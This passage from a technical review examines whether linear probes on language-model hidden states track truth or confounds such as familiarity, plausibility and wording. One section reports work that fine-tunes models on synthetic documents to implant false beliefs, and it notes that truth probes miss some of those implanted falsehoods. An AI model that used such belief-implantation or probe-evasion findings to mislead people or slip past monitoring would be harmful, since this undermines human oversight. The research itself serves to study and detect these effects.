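The dataset's scoring rule introduces another cue, because the prompt also rewards the likely answer. A probe that scores obedient answers as honest would fail here even if it ignored probability. Von Klinski and colleagues also built two other datasets. In one, the false answer agrees with a persona's stated belief, and the AUROC of existing probes ranged from 0 to 1. In the other, only the false answer follows a formatting instruction, and all but one of the probes had an AUROC below 0.4.

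Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on statements about cities, translations and chemical symbols, plus questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly. On these questions, the model gave the false answer more than 99% of the two candidate answers' combined probability. The new probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on all three confounder datasets. They say this is unsurprising, because they designed its training data to remove those cues.

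Its role-play result is more informative. Llama 3.3 70B answered questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and both the true and the false answers followed the same character prompt. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.885 for the chat version of the city and translation probe. The test excluded questions that the model answered incorrectly in its normal assistant role, based on five sampled answers per question. This checks the model's knowledge more directly than the perplexity filter that Servedio and colleagues used.

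### Invented names

Unfamiliar names can also be used to test what a probe responds to. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) built three datasets in which some statements are about things that do not exist. They label these statements "neither" because a model has no information to support either the statement or its negation.

| Dataset | Statements | True example | "Neither" example |
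|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 7,252 | The city of Mâcon is located in France. | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical Indications | 6,903 | PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors. | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word Definitions | 8,500 | Corsage is a synonym of a nosegay. | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

They invented names by counting how often each short run of letters follows another in real names and generating new names with the same probabilities, so the invented names look much like real ones. They then removed any that turned out to exist. Of 500 generated city names, 310 remained after a search of the GeoNames database and 219 after a Google search that also excluded close misspellings. The sentences with invented names use the same templates as those with real names.

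Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested several probes on 16 openly released models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the probes, a mass-mean probe, TTPD and one based on principal components, had learned only to separate true from false. To let these probes abstain, they used conformal prediction, which sets thresholds on held-out examples so that the set of labels it outputs includes the correct one with a chosen probability. They counted any output other than "true" alone or "false" alone as "neither". All three probes still often confidently labelled statements about invented names as true or false.

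The mass-mean formula suggests how this can happen even when familiarity is balanced in the training data. In that case, the probe's direction is $2\theta_t$. Now suppose that an invented name shifts the hidden state by $\theta_u$ and that the model computes nothing about the truth of the statement. On average, the probe's score is

$$2\,\theta_t\cdot\theta_u,$$

which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. Training on real names does nothing to make them so. Balancing a dataset stops a probe from learning familiarity as a cue, but it does not guarantee that the probe will be neutral about unfamiliar names.

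These labels may not be mistakes. One could reasonably say that "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is false, because there is no such city, and that its negation is true. A probe would be following that rule if it labelled all affirmative statements about invented places false and all negated ones true, but if it labelled both kinds false, it would be responding to the names.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained probes on all three classes. Their method, sAwMIL, uses the hidden states of every token instead of only the last. It combines three linear probes, each separating one class from the other two. It was more accurate and transferred better than the probes trained only on true and false statements. They conclude that language models encode a third signal, distinct from truth and falsehood.

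A detector for unfamiliar names would also produce this result, since invented names appear in every "neither" statement and no others. The names may also be recognisable in other ways, because tokenizers may split them into unusual pieces and a quarter of the invented countries have a random addition such as "Republic of" or "Kingdom". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether invented names are a good substitute for facts that a model doesn't know.

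Familiarity could also account for their finding that the "true" and "false" directions are not exact opposites. Suppose the hidden states of true statements average $\theta_t$, those of false statements $-\theta_t$, and those of statements about invented names $\theta_u$, at right angles to $\theta_t$. If the three classes are equally large, the mean-difference directions that separate each class from the other two are

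$$\text{true: }\tfrac32\theta_t-\tfrac12\theta_u,\qquad \text{false: }-\tfrac32\theta_t-\tfrac12\theta_u.$$

Both directions point away from the invented names, so they partly agree. If $|\theta_u|^2=3|\theta_t|^2$, the cosine of the angle between them is $-0.5$ instead of $-1$. Adding the third class to the training data is enough to keep the two directions from being exact opposites, even though truth and falsehood are on a single axis in this example.

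The study also doesn't distinguish errors caused by a confounded probe from errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a model may never have encountered a real place such as Bissau, in which case a "true" or "false" label doesn't match what the model knows. But they use the "neither" label only for invented names. A true statement about an obscure drug is therefore labeled "true" even if the model has no information about the drug, and a probe that abstains on it is marked wrong.

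### Fictional names

Invented statements are unfamiliar to a model and also have no real-world truth value. Fiction separates these two properties, because a model may have read a great deal about Gotham City. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, added fictional statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" to the same three datasets.

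Their test measures how much a probe changes when the definition of truth changes. They first trained sAwMIL to separate true statements from everything else, which included false, fictional and invented statements, as well as random vectors with the same mean and variance as real hidden states. They then relabelled one of these groups as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many genuinely true test statements it labelled differently. The results below combine all 16 models. They also include the average distance between each group's hidden states and those of true statements, which reflects how far the values would have to move for the two distributions to match.

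| Group relabelled as true | Cities: labels changed | Cities: distance | Medical: labels changed | Medical: distance | Words: labels changed | Words: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 5% | 0.58 | 12% | 0.44 | 41% | 0.33 |
| Fiction | 1% | 2.28 | 1% | 1.30 | 9% | 1.41 |
| Random vectors | 3% | 1.37 | 4% | 1.30 | 7% | 1.09 |

Before invented word definitions were counted as true, the probe labelled about 70% of the true word definitions correctly. Afterward, it rejected nearly half of the ones it had labelled correctly. Dies and colleagues conclude that the stability of a model's representation of truth depends more on familiarity than on linguistic form. In their view, the model consistently represents fictional places as fiction but has no settled way of representing invented ones.

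Distance is a simpler explanation. Fictional statements are far from true ones in the hidden states, so a probe can move them to the other side of its boundary without changing much else. Statements about invented names are nearly as close to true statements as false ones are, so the boundary has to turn further to move them. The random vectors support this explanation, because they correspond to no text and can't be familiar to the model, yet relabelling them changed few other labels.

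Comparing fictional statements with invented ones doesn't isolate familiarity either. Dies and colleagues found that invented names have nearly the same letter patterns as real names, while fictional names have different ones. Fictional statements also mention different kinds of places, as the Pacific Ocean example shows, which could make them easy to recognise by their wording.

Gaps in the models' knowledge may explain some of the differences between topics. The original probe classified about 94% of the true city statements as true, 77% of the medical ones and 70% of the word definitions, and stability declined in the same order. Dies and colleagues attribute this order to how well the training text covers each topic, but the experiment doesn't measure what the models know.

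Invented names are an extreme case of low entity frequency, since they should never occur in a model's training text. Real names vary in how often they occur, and City Locations could be used to study the effect of that variation. Half of its 1,400 real city names belong to the most populous cities, and the other half are a random sample of the remaining cities with at least 30,000 inhabitants. If a probe gives lower scores to both true and false statements about the smaller cities, it is responding to how familiar the city is. If the scores of true and false statements instead move closer together, the model probably knows less about those cities.

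## Interventions and models trained on artificial text

Researchers can also test what a direction encodes by changing the language model. They can shift its hidden states and observe how its answers change, or control the text it is trained on. The statements can stay the same, which makes it easier to rule out wording as an explanation.

### Shifting hidden states along a probe's direction

If a model uses a direction to judge truth, moving a hidden state along that direction should change the judgment. Marks and Tegmark tested this with Spanish–English translations. Each prompt contained two translations marked "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third for the model to judge. They changed only the hidden states at the end of the third statement, adding a probe's direction if the translation was false and subtracting it if the translation was true.

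They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average activation for false training statements gave the same probe score as the average activation for true ones. For a mass-mean probe, the scaled direction is the difference between the two averages.

Let $D^+$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE})-P(\text{FALSE})$ over true translations and $D^-$ the average over false ones, with an asterisk for the values after the shift. The normalized indirect effect is

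$$\frac{D^-_*-D^-}{D^+-D^-}\ \text{(false to true)},\qquad \frac{D^+_*-D^+}{D^--D^+}\ \text{(true to false)}.$$

A value of 0 means the shift had no effect, and a value of 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. For example, if $D^+=0.6$ and $D^-=-0.4$, a shift that raises $D^-$ to $0.3$ has an effect of 0.7.

Each cell gives the effect from false to true, then from true to false:

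| Direction learned from | LLaMA-2-13B, mass-mean | LLaMA-2-13B, logistic regression | LLaMA-2-70B, mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities, negated cities | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| Larger than, smaller than | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.68, 0.27 |

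Intervening with the mass-mean direction from city statements nearly flipped the 13-billion-parameter model's answers about Spanish words. The logistic regression direction from the same statements had much less effect, although the two kinds of probe classify translations about equally well.

The scaling rule may explain part of this gap. If the logistic-regression direction is at an angle $\varphi$ to the mass-mean direction, the rule shortens its shift by a factor of $\cos\varphi$. If the answers depend only on movement along the mass-mean direction, the effect shrinks by a factor of $\cos^2\varphi$. An angle of 66 degrees would then reduce 0.77 to 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, logistic regression on cities did about as well as mass-mean, with effects of 0.55 and 0.99.

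### A direction learned without truth labels

The direction in the last row of the table comes from generated text with likely or unlikely endings, which has no truth labels, yet its mass-mean version had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in LLaMA-2-13B. An effect on the model's answers therefore does not prove that a direction encodes truth, which is a problem for the whole method. Marks and Tegmark call this direction a surprisingly good baseline that is still weaker than the truth directions. It was weaker than the mass-mean directions from cities, but in the same model it had more effect than any logistic-regression direction and more than the mass-mean direction from the combined number comparisons.

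Marks and Tegmark suggest that the effect may come from the 0.95 correlation between truth and log probability in the translations. A shift towards "probable" would then have nearly the same result as a shift towards "true". This explanation also requires the model's "TRUE" answers to depend on probability, which the correlation alone doesn't show. They list the effect among their unanswered questions.

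The published effects are for affirmative translations only. Repeating the experiment on negated translations would help distinguish truth from plausibility, because truth and probability are negatively correlated in those statements. If the model's answers depend on truth, a truth direction should still push them towards "TRUE", while a plausibility direction should push them towards "FALSE".

Adding smaller-than statements to the larger-than training data made the probes more accurate on translations but reduced the mass-mean effects in LLaMA-2-13B from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. If each hidden state is a sum of truth and number order, as before, the larger-than direction is $2(\theta_t+\theta_d)$ and the combined direction is $2\theta_t$. If effects also add up, number order would account for a third to two-thirds of the larger-than direction's effect. These shares are rough because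 effects on answer probabilities don't add up exactly.

A direction derived from number comparisons changes answers about translations. Shared words can't explain this, because Garg's text classifier performed at chance level when transferred between the two. But the number-order component can't represent truth, because it gives the wrong label for every smaller-than statement.

For cities, adding the negated statements slightly increased the effects, so the association between a city and its country is unlikely to explain the changed answers. The city result is therefore better evidence for a truth direction than the larger-than result. However, plausibility could still produce much of the same effect, as the direction from likely text shows.

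### Controls for interventions

The simplest control is a random direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that random directions changed a model's error rate by 0.8 percentage points and directions at right angles to the learned one changed it by 0.3. This shows that an arbitrary disturbance of the same kind doesn't have the learned direction's effect, but a confound could still explain that effect. The experiment used TruthfulQA, where correct answers contain more negation, so the learned direction might represent negation rather than truth, and a comparison with random directions wouldn't detect this.

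Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead compare how much a shift changes the log probability of correct tokens and of random tokens. If $\Delta$ is the average change, their measure is in essence

$$\Delta_{\text{correct}}-\Delta_{\text{random}}.$$

A shift that makes every token more likely by the same factor scores zero. But a correct answer is usually more closely associated with the subject than a random token is, so a direction that represents association rather than truth could pass this test.

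According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a successful shift identifies a "control handle". To claim that the model represents the concept, researchers would need further evidence, such as transfer to other kinds of text and effects confined to that concept. The city direction meets the transfer condition because it changes answers about translations. The direction from likely text also meets it, so whether the effects are confined to the concept matters more here.

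The direction that best changes a model's answers may also differ from the one that best detects truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that directions specific to one domain changed a model's behaviour much more effectively than general truth directions. A large effect on behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents truth across domains.

### Changing what the model has learned

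Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, changed a model's knowledge instead of its hidden states. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 synthetic documents that presented a false claim as true (for example, that cakes normally bake at 450°F) and 40,000 ordinary web documents. They then trained a truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and applied it to statements about the implanted claim.

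After the extra training, the probe usually labelled the implanted claim true and the fact it replaced false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. A text classifier trained on the same 200 examples could not produce this reversal, because it would label the statements the same way before and after the extra training. The probe must therefore have detected something the model had learned.

The probe may not be tracking truth. The synthetic documents also made the false claim more familiar and more probable, and a probe for either property could reverse in the same way. Stating the false claim in a convincing system prompt often reversed the probe's output too, although models prompted this way tended to abandon the claim when challenged.

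In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in Llama 3.1 8B and looked for any linear direction that still separated the false facts from the true ones. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed all the claims about events after the model's original training cutoff and three of the five claims about earlier events.

The synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and one component of a probe responded to how normal a text seemed. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe used this difference in wording. If so, wording in the model's training text can affect a probe even when the words are absent from the test statements, and a text-only baseline on those statements would not detect this confound.

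Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, avoid truth-labelled training data. They use a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a hidden state in the middle of the model would favour at the output, and measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appear. In Qwen3-8B, these words were prominent when the text asserted a false fact. After the model was trained on documents about that fact, the words became much less prominent, but they remained prominent for false facts it had not been trained on.

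Fitting the lens requires no true/false dataset, so cues in such a dataset can't affect this measure. The measure does depend on the chosen list of words, and repeated exposure to a claim may make a model less likely to predict "wrong", just as it makes the model assign the claim a higher probability.

### Artificial text without lexical cues

Ravfogel and colleagues controlled the entire training text. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on four-token sequences made up of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. If the attributes were capitals, one sequence could be "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Each subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in a sequence are correct. Otherwise, both are random.

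No word marks a sequence as false. If every subject has a different correct attribute, each attribute is equally common in true and false sequences. The label depends on the combination of two tokens, as it does in the city statements. A linear probe on the input embeddings did no better than always choosing the more common label.

The model still has a reason to track truth, because the first attribute shows whether the second will be correct. With many possible attributes, knowing this reduces the average loss on the last token by

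$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is 1 bit when half of the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are, as in the main experiment.

"True" here means only that an attribute is the one that usually follows its subject, so the model would treat a falsehood the same way if the text repeated it consistently. Krestnikov (2026) reports a related result in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, for models trained on both correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical problems. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from copying the training frequencies. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, the correct solution received only 43.5% to 48.8%, depending on the model. The models seem to favor consistent patterns, whether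 or not they are true.

### How the linear separation arises

To explain the mechanism, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer model with fixed embeddings. Write $e_z$ for the vector of token $z$ as an input and $u_z$ for its vector as an output. During training, the model learns to let the subject $x$ contribute $-e_x+u_{g(x)}$ and the attribute $y$ contribute $e_{g^{-1}(y)}-u_y$, where $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which $y$ belongs. With all coefficients set to 1, the sum is

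$$-e_x+e_{g^{-1}(y)}+u_{g(x)}-u_y.$$

If $y$ is correct, the terms cancel. If it is wrong, all four remain and the vector is longer.

A linear probe still can't separate the two cases. Each vector is a subject part plus an attribute part, so the argument about Paris and Hanoi applies.

Layer normalization then divides each vector by its length, which makes separation possible. At the attribute's position, the vector contains the attribute's own embedding, a position vector and half of the sum above. The embedding and the position vector each have length 1, so the whole vector has length $\sqrt2$ for a true pair and $\sqrt3$ for a false one. After division, the position component is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ for true pairs and $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ for false ones. A probe can tell them apart from this component alone.

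Normalization also makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true pair, because dividing by a smaller length leaves the other components larger. The model can therefore use the truth of the first pair to predict the second attribute.

### Two phases of training

In the main experiment, the one-layer model had to learn its embeddings and attention as well as 512 facts. In the first 1,000 training batches, it memorised the facts and predicted the correct second attribute with probability close to 1, even in false sequences. A linear probe began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident of the correct attribute after a false pair.

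In models with 256-dimensional hidden states, the probe's final AUROC was 0.86 to 0.91 at the second subject, depending on the number of facts, but only 0.57 to 0.60 at the first attribute. Learned attention allowed the model to compare the first subject and attribute later, at the second subject. When every training sequence was true, the fully trained model did not separate true sequences from false ones.

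Ravfogel and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work that linked truthfulness to the vocabulary of different kinds of writers. They claim that language models also learn an abstract truth dimension that doesn't depend on vocabulary and emerges more slowly. Their experiments support the first part of this claim, because a truth direction appeared even though the text had no lexical cues. For the same reason, the experiments can't show that it emerges more slowly than the use of lexical cues. The delay they measured was between memorising facts and separating true from false. Adding a word that occurs mostly in false sequences would test the claim about speed directly, and might also show whether an easy cue delays the truth direction or replaces it.

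*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) represents the earlier view. It trained models on equations attributed to four artificial agents. In one version, some agents formed a truthful group, while in the other, each agent was truthful about different operations. Probes predicted whether the model's next answer would be truthful, and the paper argues that the probes need the truthful group to generalize predictably to new operations. But each equation named its agent, so a probe could use the name as a cue. The sequences in the toy model by Ravfogel and colleagues have no such label.

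### From the toy model to pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences from CounterFact, pairing each with another of the same truth value. They trained small transformers on one relation at a time, such as where people worked. The models again memorised the facts first, and by the end of training their last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. They didn't test whether the direction transfers between relations or report how accurately the text alone predicts the labels. If some answers were more common in true sentences than in false ones, the words themselves could again have helped reveal the label.

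They then tested Llama 3 8B, which was trained on ordinary text. In sentences about which language a person spoke, the model gave the correct language a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding three times the difference between the average hidden states for true and false sentences at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. This fits their theory, but they report no comparison with a direction computed from text without truth labels, so the problem raised by Marks and Tegmark's likely-text direction applies here too.

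To follow a real language model through training, they used saved versions of the open model Pythia-6.9B. For each version, they measured how often it completed a fact correctly and how well a probe classified the surrounding statements as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
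| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two measures rose together for much of training, without the long gap seen in the toy model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because Pythia kept encountering new facts. The separation in Pythia developed gradually across many layers, and they found no evidence that layer normalization created it.

The toy model therefore shows that a linear truth direction can arise without lexical cues, but it doesn't show what probes detect in pretrained models. Its training text also favours such a direction much more than the annotated news articles do. The two attributes in a toy sequence are always both correct or both random, whereas false events in the articles clustered much less strongly.
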